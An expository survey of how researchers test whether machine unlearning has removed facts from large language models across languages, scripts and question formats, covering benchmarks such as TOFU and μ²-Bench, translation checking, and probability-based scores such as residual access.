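# Measuring residual factual knowledge across languages and formats after unlearning

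## What it means to check removal in another language

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer reveals chosen parts of its training data. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the usual targets are private details, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge. European and Californian privacy laws give people a right to have their data deleted. The surest way to honour such a request would be to retrain the model without the data, but this is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers adjust the finished model and then test whether the facts are gone.

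Researchers have mostly tested unlearning in English, but the same models answer in many other languages, and a model that no longer states a fact in English may still state it in Hindi. Failing a Hindi question after unlearning doesn't by itself show that the fact was removed. The model may have failed the same question beforehand, because its Hindi was poor or because the translator garbled the question.

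### The standard experiment

Nobody can list everything in a modern model's training data, so when a test uses real people, researchers don't know how often, or in which languages, the data mentioned them. *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by inventing the people, so the experimenter controls every exposure the model has to them. It consists of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. GPT-4 wrote the profiles, but the researchers chose the birthplaces, birth years, genres and parents' jobs, after a trial without fixed details in which GPT-4 placed most births in the 1970s and filled the book titles with "echoes" and "whispers".

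The experimenter first trains an existing model on all 4,000 questions and answers to get the fine-tuned model. The experimenter then picks 2, 10 or 20 of the authors as the forget set, leaves the others as the retain set, and applies an unlearning method to get the unlearned model. Another model, the retain-only reference, gets the same training without the forget set. It shows how a model behaves when it was never trained on that data, and a perfect unlearned model would behave the same way.

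Six unlearning methods recur in the literature:

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, changing the model's weights so that the correct answers become less likely.
- Gradient difference does the same while continuing ordinary training on the retain set, to limit the damage to everything else.
- NPO, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced as a fix for the collapse that gradient ascent can cause, treats each forget-set answer as the rejected response in preference training and uses a frozen copy of the model for comparison.
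- SimNPO, from *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), drops the frozen copy and, as *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it, penalises the average log-probability of the answer directly.
- RMU belongs to a family called representation misdirection, which alters the model's internal activations on forget-set text and tries to leave its behaviour on other text alone.
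- LingTea, the only one of the six designed for several languages, lowers the probability of the forget set in all of them and, on retained text, keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself wherever that copy predicts the text with confidence.

To extend the experiment to other languages, researchers translate the questions and answers and test all three models on them. In the largest such test, *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) covered 174 combinations of language and script. For each of 27 languages, they taught three small open models the facts in that language, then used SimNPO, RMU or gradient difference to unlearn them in the same language. To compare the methods fairly, they stopped each one once it had closed 95% of the gap between the fine-tuned model and the retain-only reference in that language.

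The facts often remained accessible in other languages. With RMU, only 18% of those languages reached 90% removal, and in the worst one the model kept about three quarters of its access to the facts. Gradient difference removed more, with 71% of languages reaching 90% removal and about a quarter of the access left in the worst. But it also distorted the model's answers in the other languages, on average making the correct answer less likely than it was under the retain-only reference, which had never seen the facts.

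### How a fact reaches a language

A model can acquire a fact in Hindi by direct training, when its training data contains the fact in Hindi, or by spread, when the data contains it only in another language, such as English. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built *μ²-Bench* around this distinction. They teach and unlearn facts in four training languages, then also test the model in four held-out languages used in neither step. Any of these facts that the model produces in a held-out language must have been acquired there by spread.

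A fact taught to a model in one language spreads to other languages, but unevenly. Skow and colleagues measured this spread as the rise in the probability, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a model gives to the correct answer. The rise averaged 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the language of teaching, 0.47 when only the language of the question changed, and 0.09 when both changed. A tester who asks in Hindi and scores only Hindi answers is therefore probably using one of the weaker ways to detect a fact taught in English.

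Results are also hard to interpret when knowledge learned in one language spreads only weakly to others. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about the TOFU authors in English and scored its answers by meaning. Before unlearning, it scored 93 in English, but 14 in Chinese, 11 in German, 15 in Russian and 10 in Turkish. Unlearning in English then lowered the English score by 90 points and the Turkish score by 4. The Turkish score had only 10 points to lose, and some of those may have been lucky guesses, so the small drop doesn't show that the knowledge resisted unlearning in Turkish.

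### How the question arose

Two groups raised the problem in June 2024. Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, tested XGLM and BLOOM, two families of multilingual models. They chose 32 sentences to unlearn, each in ten languages, from FLORES-200, a collection of parallel translations. A separate experiment used 32 general facts in nine languages from BMLAMA-53. For the sentences, they measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word). When they unlearned only the English sentences, BLOOM's accuracy on the versions in other languages barely fell, so they designed an unlearning method called LingTea. Applied to all ten languages, LingTea cut the larger BLOOM model's accuracy on those sentences from 35.8% to 17.8% in English, and from 27.2% to 17.0% on average in four languages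 with little training data.

The study established the problem, but it is weak evidence about hidden facts. Before unlearning, the BLOOM model predicted 36.6% of the tokens in English test sentences outside the forget set, slightly more than in the forget set itself. Most of the reported memorisation was therefore probably ordinary skill at predicting English. After LingTea, accuracy on the forget set was about half that on the test sentences, probably well below that of a model that had never seen the text. The study also used real sentences and facts, and had no model trained only on the retained data for comparison.

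In *Learn and Unlearn*, Lu and Koehn (2024) had tighter control over what the model learned. They took 100 news stories, added a false detail to each, and had GPT-4o expand them into 10,000 true articles and 2,000 false ones. They then trained nine contaminated versions of Llama 3, each on the true articles in English and the false ones in a single language: English, German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa or Armenian. A control was trained on the true articles alone. They asked 100 questions about the false details in all nine languages, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained the falsehood. The control produced almost none. The model contaminated in Hausa repeated the falsehoods in 82 answers when asked in Hausa and in at most 11 when asked in any other language. Falsehoods planted in the larger languages appeared much more often in answers in other languages.

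Lu and Koehn, who published this work in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, used gradient difference for unlearning. When the model had learned the false stories in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. When it had learned them in another language, English unlearning still removed 90% of the false answers to English questions, but in the language of the false stories it stalled after an early reduction of 55%. That model would have passed a check done only in English. Unlearning in the original language alone removed the false answers in that language but raised false answers in English by 11%. Unlearning in 20 other languages, none of them among the nine, made the problem worse in nearly every other language. Unlearning with a mixture of half English and half the original language removed nearly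 all false answers in every language tested.

The two studies seem to disagree about English. Choi and colleagues found that unlearning in English worked only in English, while Lu and Koehn found that it worked in every language, provided the model had learned the falsehood in English. The most likely explanation is that the models acquired the knowledge differently. BLOOM had trained directly on large amounts of French and Arabic text, whereas Lu and Koehn's model had learned its false stories in English, and they had spread to French from there. Skow and colleagues later also taught and unlearned information in the same language, but found that some of it remained accessible in others. However, they measured probabilities, while Lu and Koehn counted written answers, and a model can stop writing an answer while still assigning it a high probability. Maini and colleagues had already warned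 of this "illusion of forgetting" in English.

### Two errors, and a fact followed into Hindi

A tester may miss knowledge that remains, and so certify a model that will still give the fact to someone who asks differently. A tester may also report knowledge that is not there. This error is also harmful, because a developer who wrongly believes that a fact survives in forty languages may unlearn it in all forty, and Skow and colleagues found that unlearning in every language did more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in general.

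Both errors can occur at almost any step. Suppose a developer trains a model in English on the fact that Carmen Montenegro, a TOFU author, writes historical fiction. The developer then applies unlearning in English and wants to know whether the fact survives in Hindi.

Checking removal in another language requires translating both the question and the expected answer, and an error in either can distort the result. Hindi verbs mark gender, so the translator must decide whether Montenegro is a woman or a man, even though the English question doesn't specify. A wrong choice or a mangled name may prevent the model from connecting the question with what it learned, and the tester would then record the fact as removed even though the model may still know it. If "historical fiction" in the answer is translated as the Hindi word for "stories", a model that knows nothing about Montenegro could pass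 by saying that an author writes stories. Such errors are uncommon in carefully made sets. For *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), bilingual reviewers checked 400 translated TOFU items per language and passed 96.5% in Hindi and 94.25% in romanised Hindi (Hindi in Latin letters). But the smallest TOFU forget set has only 40 questions, so at those rates one or two of them would be faulty.

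The script and format of a question also affect the result. After unlearning with romanised Hindi questions, Skow and colleagues asked for the main genre of another TOFU author, Kalkidan Abera. The probability of the correct answer had fallen from 0.538 to below 0.001 in romanised Hindi, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 in the native Devanagari script. A tester who used only the romanised question would have concluded that the fact was removed. Their romanised text also uses the accented letters of scholarly transliteration, which few Hindi speakers type, so even a test in both scripts may miss the spelling that real users choose. Multiple-choice questions can overstate what a model knows unless the tester accounts for chance, since a model picking at random among four genres is right a quarter of the time.

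A model may answer a Hindi question in English, which is known as language confusion, and a tester who looks only for Hindi words will miss the disclosure. A model may also guess correctly. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) let a language model invent 20 people without restrictions, and it repeatedly made them Canadian. A model tested on such data could name the right nationality without remembering anyone, so the researchers drew the details from fixed lists instead.

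Scoring can reject a correct answer or credit a wrong one, even on the same fact. A Hindi speaker might translate "historical fiction" into Hindi or spell the English phrase in Devanagari, and a program that compares strings will accept one and reject the other. Scoring by word overlap can credit a wrong answer. The stored English answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", and a reply that changes only the last two words to "Romance" still reproduces eight of its ten words. This probably explains why Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on TOFU by word overlap before it had learned anything about the authors in that dataset. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.98.

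The last step is to compare the unlearned model with the fine-tuned model and the retain-only reference. If the unlearned model gives the wrong genre in Hindi, this counts as removal only if the fine-tuned model gave the right one. If it gives the right genre, this counts as surviving knowledge only if the retain-only reference does so less often. Studies that work with probabilities combine both checks in one figure, residual access, which is the share of the gap between the fine-tuned and retain-only models that remains after unlearning.

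In *μ²-Bench*, the reference model trains on the retained facts in both the training and the held-out languages, while the model under test has trained only in the training languages. The reference model has therefore practised answering this kind of question in the held-out languages, which can raise the probability it gives to a correctly phrased answer even when it doesn't know the fact. If its scores are raised in this way, the unlearned model will appear to retain less of the removed knowledge than it does.

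## Translated questions and how their quality is checked

A multilingual test set can contain tens of thousands of items, so researchers usually use machine translation and automate much of the checking. People usually read only a sample of the translations, or read the translations after a machine has converted them back into English.

### How researchers build the test sets

The simplest approach is to translate everything once and have native speakers check a sample. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate TOFU into nine languages, including French, Farsi, Hindi and Indonesian. They did the same for SeeGULL, a collection of national stereotypes, after rewriting it as questions. Native speakers reviewed 100 sampled items per language, found the meaning accurate and suggested only minor stylistic changes.

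When a random sample of 100 questions contains no errors, the error rate in the whole set is probably below 3%. In TOFU's set of 4,000, that could still mean about 120 questions with errors. The study unlearned only two authors, so its forget set has 40 questions, and a random 100 of the 4,000 would include one of them on average. Reading all 40 in each language would have taken less than half the effort of reading 100, and would have covered every question used to compute the forgetting scores.

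In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang and colleagues translated 3,800 questions and answers into nine languages with Google Translate. They checked every item indirectly, by translating it back into English with the same tool and having a Qwen3 model compare the result with the original. Where the two differed in meaning, they revised the translation with ChatGPT and repeated the check until a human annotator agreed that the English versions matched.

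For *μ²-Bench*, Hwang and colleagues first had GPT-5.4-mini translate each possible answer, such as "wolf" or "March", into 11 languages. Google Translate turned the words back into English, and GPT-5.4-mini compared them with the originals and retranslated any that didn't match. The researchers also wrote a short definition of each word, so that "March", for example, would be translated as the month. They then gave GPT-5.4-mini the full questions and answers to translate, together with the approved words and their definitions, and repeated the back-translation check on the results. Human annotators, who were not native speakers of the languages, read the back-translations and corrected errors that the automated checks had missed.

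Fixing the translated words in advance should make the answers more consistent. If "wolf" were translated into different Korean words in two profiles, a scorer might accept one and reject the other. The values are also everyday words with simple meanings, which are easier to translate than TOFU's descriptions of literary themes.

Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) avoided translation in *FAME* (Fictional Actors for Multilingual Erasure). They invented 200 actors and film directors for each of five languages: English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. A program drew the details of each person's life from lists, using Italian names and cities for the Italian set, for example. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a biography directly in the language, followed by 20 questions and answers, one pair for each fact. Another program checked that every item contained the person's full name and that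 addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses appeared exactly as given. It accepted close matches for the other facts.

This avoids translation errors, but it leaves no parallel questions for a cross-language test. The Italian actors are different people from the French ones, so testing whether an Italian fact survives in French still requires translating the question. Italian and French scores could also differ because some of the facts may be easier to learn or guess. And since all five languages use the Latin alphabet, FAME can't show what happens when the script changes.

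### Errors that back-translation hides

Back-translation lets people check a Thai or Urdu question without reading Thai or Urdu, but some errors don't show up in the back-translated text. Suppose a translator mistakes the birth month March for walking and writes the Spanish word "marcha". This translates back to "march", and a checker who compares the two English words will probably accept it. The definitions in *μ²-Bench* help prevent this mistake. Back-translation is more likely to miss errors when one system translates in both directions, as in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, because a system that has learned a wrong pair of words may use it both ways.

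Back-translation into English also loses anything that English doesn't express, such as the gender of a Hindi verb. In Skow and colleagues' Hindi question about Kalkidan Abera's main genre, the verb, *likhtī*, is feminine. The back-translated question would match the English original whether Abera was a woman or a man.

Clumsy wording is hard to spot for a similar reason. Translation systems tend to produce fluent English even from stilted text, so annotators who see only the English can't tell when a Thai question is worded unnaturally. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that *μ²-Bench* may contain such wording. Awkward wording can lower a model's score even when the model has lost no knowledge, because models usually give awkward sentences a lower probability than natural ones.

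A translated question can also give away its answer. In an early Chinese version of *μ²-Bench*, "What is Christopher Davis's biggest fear?" became "What is Christopher Davis's biggest fear of death?", and the correct answer was fear of death. Annotators caught the leak because the extra words appeared in the translation back into English. It probably arose because the translator saw the answer in the same prompt as the question. Comparing meanings may not catch subtler leaks, such as a verb ending that reveals a person's gender when that is the answer.

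Back-translation can also make a correct translation look wrong. One German answer in *μ²-Bench* gave Matthew Moore's favourite childhood toy as "der Drachen", which Google Translate rendered as "the dragon". The researchers say the word means both "whistle" and "dragon", and their annotators had the sentence translated again. But *der Drachen* is the normal German for a kite, which is on their list of toys, while a dragon is *der Drache*. The error was therefore probably in the back-translation, and a German speaker would have noticed it at once.

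### Screening 174 languages

Finding qualified readers is practical for nine or eleven languages but very hard for 174. Skow and colleagues therefore relied on automatic measures, first to choose a translator and then to look for languages in which its translations were poor.

Skow and colleagues tried nine models, eight from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek. Each translated TOFU items into up to 40 languages, and GPT-5.4 compared every translation with one by NLLB-200, an older system built specifically for translation, with the sources hidden. GPT-5.2-chat won most often, in 94.8% of comparisons, and they used it to translate the full set.

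The judge and the winner both come from OpenAI, which is a risk because related models may favour similar phrasing and share misunderstandings. The results suggest that the judge did not simply favour OpenAI models. DeepSeek-V3 came third with 88.9%, ahead of six OpenAI models, although its score covers 35 languages instead of 40. GPT-5.4-nano, the model most closely related to the judge, came second to last.

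The size of the winner's lead is harder to believe. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 graded the winner's French 1.53 points above NLLB's for preserving meaning, so NLLB's average was at most 3.47. That is low for short biographical text in one of the easiest languages to translate. GPT-5.4 may have scored NLLB too low, perhaps because it gives higher scores to the style of newer language models. As Skow and colleagues note, beating NLLB also doesn't show that a translation is good. A bad translation can beat NLLB's in a language where NLLB is very weak.

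To look for bad translations, they combined four kinds of evidence:

- COMETKiwi, a model that estimates the quality of a translation from the original and the translation alone, scored a sample from each language.
- They also scored NLLB's translations with COMETKiwi and subtracted these scores from their own. This partly corrects for languages that COMETKiwi marks down whatever the translation.
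- NLLB translated the text back into English. They compared the result with the original in two ways: by shared words and letter sequences, using a score called chrF++, and by similarity of meaning, using numerical representations of the two texts.
- They counted the question-answer pairs for which translation failed or produced an unusable record.

For everything except failures, they set the cutoff by comparing languages with one another. They measured how far each language's score was from the median score. The median of those distances, multiplied by 1.4826, estimates the standard deviation without letting a few very low scores distort it. A language counted as an outlier if its score was more than three of these estimated standard deviations below the median. With COMETKiwi, the median was 0.768 and the cutoff 0.301, so a language could pass with less than half the median score.

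| Measure | Cutoff | Languages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi score | below 0.301 | 0 |
| COMETKiwi score minus NLLB's score | below −0.062 | 1 |
| Back-translation: shared wording (chrF++) | below 42.8 | 4 |
| Back-translation: similarity of meaning | below 0.789 | 7 |
| Failed question-answer pairs | over 50% | 19 |

Skow and colleagues excluded a language only if it was an outlier on at least two of the first four measures. Failed pairs didn't count, so a language could pass even if more than half its pairs had failed. They excluded Chokwe, Dyula, Fon and Tosk Albanian. Three more languages were outliers on one measure.

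The rule is also lenient because it compares languages with one another. It finds those that are unusually bad, but if many translations were poor, the cutoff would fall too. And because it uses averages for whole languages, a language's scores would barely change on any of these measures if one answer in ten named the wrong genre, even though that would be a serious fault in its test.

The two measures behind the four exclusions also provide less evidence than they appear to, because both score the same back-translation. If NLLB translates a language badly, that language will fail on both measures, however good the translation being checked was. The table implies that at least three of the four languages, and probably all of them, failed on both. The exclusion of Tosk Albanian is the most doubtful. Tosk is the basis of standard Albanian, which has millions of speakers, and Hwang and colleagues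 used Albanian as a training language in *Knowledge Beyond Language*. A technical fault or a bad back-translation seems more likely than GPT-5.2 being unable to write Albanian.

Skow and colleagues stopped using the four languages to teach facts to models, but still asked questions in them. Translation errors do more harm in testing than in teaching. A model taught a garbled question with a garbled answer memorises both, and then passes when the tester repeats the question. In *μ²-Bench*, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 model scored 100% in its training languages, which it could have done however bad the translations were. In a held-out language, the model has not been trained on the garbled question and has to interpret it. As a second safeguard, when Skow and colleagues count how many languages reach a given level of removal, they leave out those in which the fine-tuned model showed little sign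 of knowing the facts. This would usually exclude languages with thoroughly broken translations, but keep those with a moderate share of errors.

### Human translations

Skow and colleagues also ran a smaller test with human translations. They took 100 news documents from LORELEI (Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents), a collection made for developing language technology, with versions in English, Hindi, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese. The test therefore uses published sentences and avoids the typical errors of machine translation.

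These documents give researchers less control because the stories are real, so a model may have read about the same events before the experiment began, perhaps in several languages. The task also differs, since the model continues a document instead of answering a question. Skow and colleagues' method for choosing which languages to unlearn in helped less on these documents than on TOFU, but because so much else changed, the difference doesn't show how much translation quality contributed.

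In *Thesis Proposal*, Bronec and Helcl (2026) plan to combine human checking with facts made for the purpose. Annotators would review 1,000 items per language, starting with languages the authors' colleagues can read, such as Czech, Slovak, Norwegian and Greek. If a random sample of that size contained no errors, it would suggest an error rate below about 0.3%, compared with about 3% for a sample of 100. Czech and Slovak speakers largely understand one another, and Greek has its own script, so the set would also allow a comparison between a close pair of languages and a distant one.

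### Names

In a question about an invented person, only the name identifies the person to the model. If the target language uses a different script, the translator can keep the name in Latin letters or transliterate it (respell it by sound).

Hwang and colleagues left names unchanged in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, reasoning that the model has encountered these people only in the experiment and so needs a consistent name to identify them in each language. The published examples from *μ²-Bench* also keep names like Christopher Davis in Latin letters, even in Chinese sentences.

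But keeping the names in Latin letters gives the model the same cue in every language. A model taught about Christopher Davis in English can recognise the name in a Chinese question and recall the fact even if it understands little else. The test may then overstate how easily a Chinese user could get the fact by writing the name in Chinese characters. For *μ²-Bench*, Hwang and colleagues chose answers whose spellings have little in common across languages, to reduce this kind of overlap, but names in Latin letters bring it back in the question. The problem also affects Latvian, a held-out language that uses Latin letters but normally respells foreign names and adds a grammatical ending.

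Transliteration comes closer to what many users would type, but it can keep the model from connecting the name to the person. In the Hindi question from Skow and colleagues, Kalkidan Abera's name is written in Devanagari as the equivalent of *Kālkidān Aberā*. The translator had to guess which vowels were long, and another translator might have guessed differently. An invented name has no settled Hindi spelling, whereas a famous person's name usually has one that the model has seen many times next to the facts. A model taught about Abera only in English might therefore fail to recognise her name in Hindi, while it would more easily recall facts about a real person.

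Leaving the choice to the translation system can produce a mixture of translated and untranslated names. In examples from Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, Google Translate treated the surname of the TOFU author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as an ordinary word, producing "Al-Koweïtien" in French and "al-Kuwait" in Indonesian. One question asks where this author was born, and the answer is Kuwait City, Kuwait. The English surname hints at the answer, and the Indonesian version contains the country's name. After unlearning in English with NPO, the model still answered the French question with Kuwait, which the researchers present as a sign that the knowledge survived in French. It may have, but a model that had forgotten the author could have guessed the same answer from the surname.

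None of these studies compared the two spellings of the name in otherwise identical questions. Skow and colleagues compared Hindi scripts, but they changed the script of the whole question, including the name. A tester could isolate the effect of the name's spelling by asking each Hindi question with both spellings, before and after unlearning. If the fine-tuned model answered only the version in Latin letters before unlearning, its failure on the other version afterward would not show whether unlearning had removed the fact.

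### How translation errors change the results

It is hard to tell how much of a low score comes from translation. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues combined several tests of what a model should still know into one utility score. Before unlearning, their model scored 0.58 in English and 0.39 in Hindi, although they had taught it the facts in both languages. They could not determine how much of the gap came from English being the original language of the questions and how much from the model being weaker in other languages. Giving one model both machine and human translations of the same questions would test the effect of translation directly, but none of these teams did this.

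The results from *μ²-Bench* give a rough upper limit on the share of questions ruined by translation. With the largest forget set, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 model answered 79% of the questions correctly in the held-out languages. A model can answer a ruined question only by luck, so translation had probably ruined no more than about a fifth of them. The smaller Qwen2.5 model answered only 41% of the same questions correctly in one group of held-out languages and 24% in the other, so most of its failures must have had other causes. The limit would be less reliable if many questions gave away their answers or were easy to guess.

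Suppose a tester asks 100 questions in Hindi, a held-out language, and translation ruins a fifth of them. With perfect translations, the fine-tuned model would answer 90 correctly, the unlearned model 30 and the retain-only reference none, so a third of the knowledge would have survived unlearning. The table shows how different kinds of translation error would change this result if they were spread evenly across the facts.

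| Condition of the 100 questions | Fine-tuned | Unlearned | Retain-only | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All well translated | 90 | 30 | 0 | 33% |
| 20 that no model can answer | 72 | 24 | 0 | 33% |
| 20 garbled, but the fine-tuned model still answers 9 of them | 81 | 24 | 0 | 30% |
| 20 that give away the answer | 92 | 44 | 20 | 33% |

If no model can answer the 20 bad questions, every raw score falls by a fifth, but the surviving share stays the same. A tester who looked only at the unlearned model would see 24 correct answers instead of 30 and overestimate how well the unlearning had worked. Comparing the scores before and after unlearning corrects this if the errors affect both models equally.

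Translation errors may not affect the original and unlearned models equally. A model that knows a fact well might recognise a garbled question from the name and one or two surviving words, while a model with only a weak trace of the fact might not. In the table, this lowers the surviving share to 30%. Chance can distort the share even more. If the errors fell evenly, 6 of the 20 ruined questions would concern facts that the unlearned model still knew. If 12 did, the model would answer only 18 questions correctly, and the share would fall to 25%. Such an uneven split is more likely with a small forget set, where a few questions can decide the result.

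Questions that give away their answers raise scores instead. Dividing 44 by 92 would suggest that 48% of the knowledge had survived, but the retain-only reference also answers those 20 questions, and subtracting its 20 from both scores brings the share back to 33%. This works only if the reference is tested on exactly the same questions, faults included, and is equally good at picking out the answers they give away.

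## The probability a model gives to the correct answer

Counting correct answers can miss a fact that a model has partly retained. Suppose an unlearned model is asked for Carmen Montenegro's genre, and the correct answer is "historical fiction". The model might give "romance" a 50% chance and "historical fiction" 40%. If it always writes its most likely answer, it writes "romance", and the tester records a failure. But a model that had never seen the fact might give "historical fiction" only 2%. Testers can detect the remaining knowledge by reading the probability of the correct answer directly from the model.

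### Computing the score

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. To score a known answer, the tester feeds in the question followed by the correct answer, and records the probability that the model gave to each token of that answer. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the model always continues from the correct text, whatever it would have written itself. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get tiny products, so Maini and colleagues correct for length by taking the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer:

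answer probability = P(answer | question)^(1/*n*)

The sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" has ten tokens if each word counts as one. A model that was not trained on this fact might give 0.95 to each of the first eight words, 0.02 to "Historical" and 0.90 to "Fiction". The product is about 0.012, and the score is its tenth root, 0.64. A model trained on the fact might give "Historical" 0.98 instead, and would score 0.95. The first model gave the right genre only a 2% chance, yet its score of 0.64 could be mistaken for partial knowledge. The score is this high because most of the sentence repeats the question or follows from grammar, so most of its words are easy to predict. It therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a reference model.

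This method doesn't require anyone to interpret a written answer, so it works even if the model would have replied in the wrong language, refused or produced gibberish. But it scores one exact sentence, usually the one the unlearning method was trying to suppress. A model can give that sentence a low probability and still be able to state the fact in other words.

The score also doesn't show what the model would write. Maini and colleagues describe a case, the reverse of the "illusion of forgetting", in which the correct answer becomes much less likely but remains more likely than any alternative, so the model still writes it. Some studies therefore also have a judge read the written answers.

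### Scripts that split into more tokens

Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, build their vocabularies from strings that are frequent in a large sample of text. Common English words usually get a token of their own. Words in a script that is rare in the sample may break into single letters, or even into the bytes that encode each letter. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) gives the average number of tokens per word for several models on the same FLORES-200 sentences:

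| Model | English | Hindi | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.24 | 1.39 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.26 | 4.75 | 13.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.24 | 2.67 | 16.78 |

Older tokenisers could be worse for Hindi. In *Tokka-Bench* (2026), GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, needed 7.5 tokens for the average Hindi word.

Taking the root overcorrects for these differences. Suppose a model gives a one-word answer a 25% chance in both English and Hindi. In English the word is one token, so the score is 0.25. In Hindi it is four tokens. The first gets 0.25, and the other three get almost 1 because they only complete the word. The product is still about 0.25, but its fourth root is 0.71. With the same 25% chance, a word of 16 tokens, the length of many Odia words in Llama 3.1, would score 0.92.

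Per-token scores should not be compared across different ways of splitting text, a rule that *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) traces to work by Mielke in 2019. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested how much this matters using 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. Texts that were split into more tokens got better per-token scores, with a rank correlation of 0.93. BLOOM, whose training data contained little Russian, scored better per token on Russian than on English, Chinese or Arabic.

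*Apples to Apples?* recommends adding up the log-probabilities of the whole text, without dividing by its length, and comparing languages only on translations of the same content. Token count had no significant effect on that score. But in a comparison of English and German, the ranking was unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled only at about 500, which is more than the 400 questions in the largest TOFU forget set.

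### Residual access

Comparing models within one language avoids part of the problem, because all of them split the answer in the same way. Skow and colleagues average the answer probabilities over all questions on a route, meaning one combination of question language and answer language, and then calculate residual access:

R = (pU − pO) / (pFT − pO)

Here pU is the average for the unlearned model, pO for the retain-only reference (O for "oracle") and pFT for the fine-tuned model. If these are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.60, then R = 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30, so the unlearned model retains 30% of the access it gained from training on the forget set. An R of 0 means that the unlearned model's average matches the reference, and an R of 1 means that unlearning left the average unchanged.

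R can also fall below zero. If the unlearned model scored 0.05 instead of 0.25, R would be −0.10, because the model would now give the correct answer less probability than one that had never seen it. A negative R doesn't mean the facts were removed more thoroughly than at R = 0. When R is averaged over languages, negative values in some languages can cancel positive values in others and hide facts that survive there. If the fine-tuned model barely knew the facts, the denominator is close to zero and R becomes unstable.

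R doesn't fully remove the effect of token counts either. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the whole answer a probability of 0.64, the unlearned model gives it 0.01 and the reference gives it 0.0001. The table shows R when the same answer takes two, four or eight tokens.

| Tokens in the answer | Fine-tuned | Unlearned | Retain-only | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 27% |
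| 8 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 39% |

A fact can therefore seem to survive unlearning better in Odia than in English only because the Odia answer takes more tokens. Skow and colleagues tested models including Llama 3 and Qwen3 in 174 languages and scripts, so token counts may have raised some of the residuals they measured in rarer scripts. One remedy would be to use the length of the English answer as *n* in every language, so that splitting a translation into more tokens no longer changes its score.

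### Ten languages in one model

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues fine-tuned Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, on TOFU in ten languages at once. They then made the model unlearn two TOFU authors in one language, measured the answer probability in all ten, and repeated this for every language with each of three methods. The table gives the average probability of the forget-set answers after unlearning with gradient difference. Each row is a test language, and each of the last ten columns is a language used for unlearning.

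| Tested in | Fine-tuned | Retain-only | En | Fr | Fa | Ar | Hi | He | Id | Ru | Ja | Ko |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (En) | .98 | .09 | .00 | .32 | .67 | .68 | .78 | .63 | .34 | .45 | .69 | .29 |
| French (Fr) | .96 | .10 | .24 | .03 | .63 | .63 | .78 | .59 | .28 | .50 | .68 | .42 |
| Farsi (Fa) | .91 | .10 | .65 | .64 | .00 | .53 | .63 | .59 | .60 | .60 | .68 | .67 |
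| Arabic (Ar) | .91 | .10 | .63 | .61 | .41 | .01 | .71 | .52 | .58 | .59 | .73 | .70 |
| Hindi (Hi) | .98 | .31 | .86 | .86 | .75 | .88 | .04 | .84 | .82 | .80 | .75 | .78 |
| Hebrew (He) | .92 | .11 | .61 | .62 | .58 | .64 | .76 | .01 | .56 | .61 | .72 | .73 |
| Indonesian (Id) | .95 | .08 | .28 | .25 | .59 | .62 | .82 | .58 | .00 | .43 | .70 | .42 |
| Russian (Ru) | .90 | .08 | .45 | .45 | .52 | .64 | .69 | .55 | .50 | .01 | .66 | .58 |
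| Japanese (Ja) | .91 | .13 | .57 | .65 | .65 | .74 | .56 | .66 | .66 | .62 | .00 | .34 |
| Korean (Ko) | .93 | .10 | .30 | .41 | .67 | .75 | .63 | .69 | .50 | .63 | .29 | .00 |

The researchers divided each result by the fine-tuned probability, without subtracting the reference. On that scale, perfect removal would give 0.09 in English but 0.32 in Hindi, because the retain-only model already gives Hindi answers a probability of 0.31. Token counts may explain why the Hindi probability starts so high. *Beyond Fertility* (Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2025) compared six tokenisers, including that of a larger Aya-Expanse model, on common words in seven languages. Hindi had the fewest single-token words in all six, but the study didn't test Farsi, Hebrew or Korean. The Hindi answers may also be easier to guess from the questions.

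Residual access allows a fairer comparison. After unlearning in English, residual access was 16% in French, 23% in Indonesian and 24% in Korean, but 68% in Farsi and 82% in Hindi. It averaged 49% over the nine other languages, compared with 73% after unlearning in Hindi. In the language of unlearning, every value was negative, from −0.08 in French to −0.40 in Hindi.

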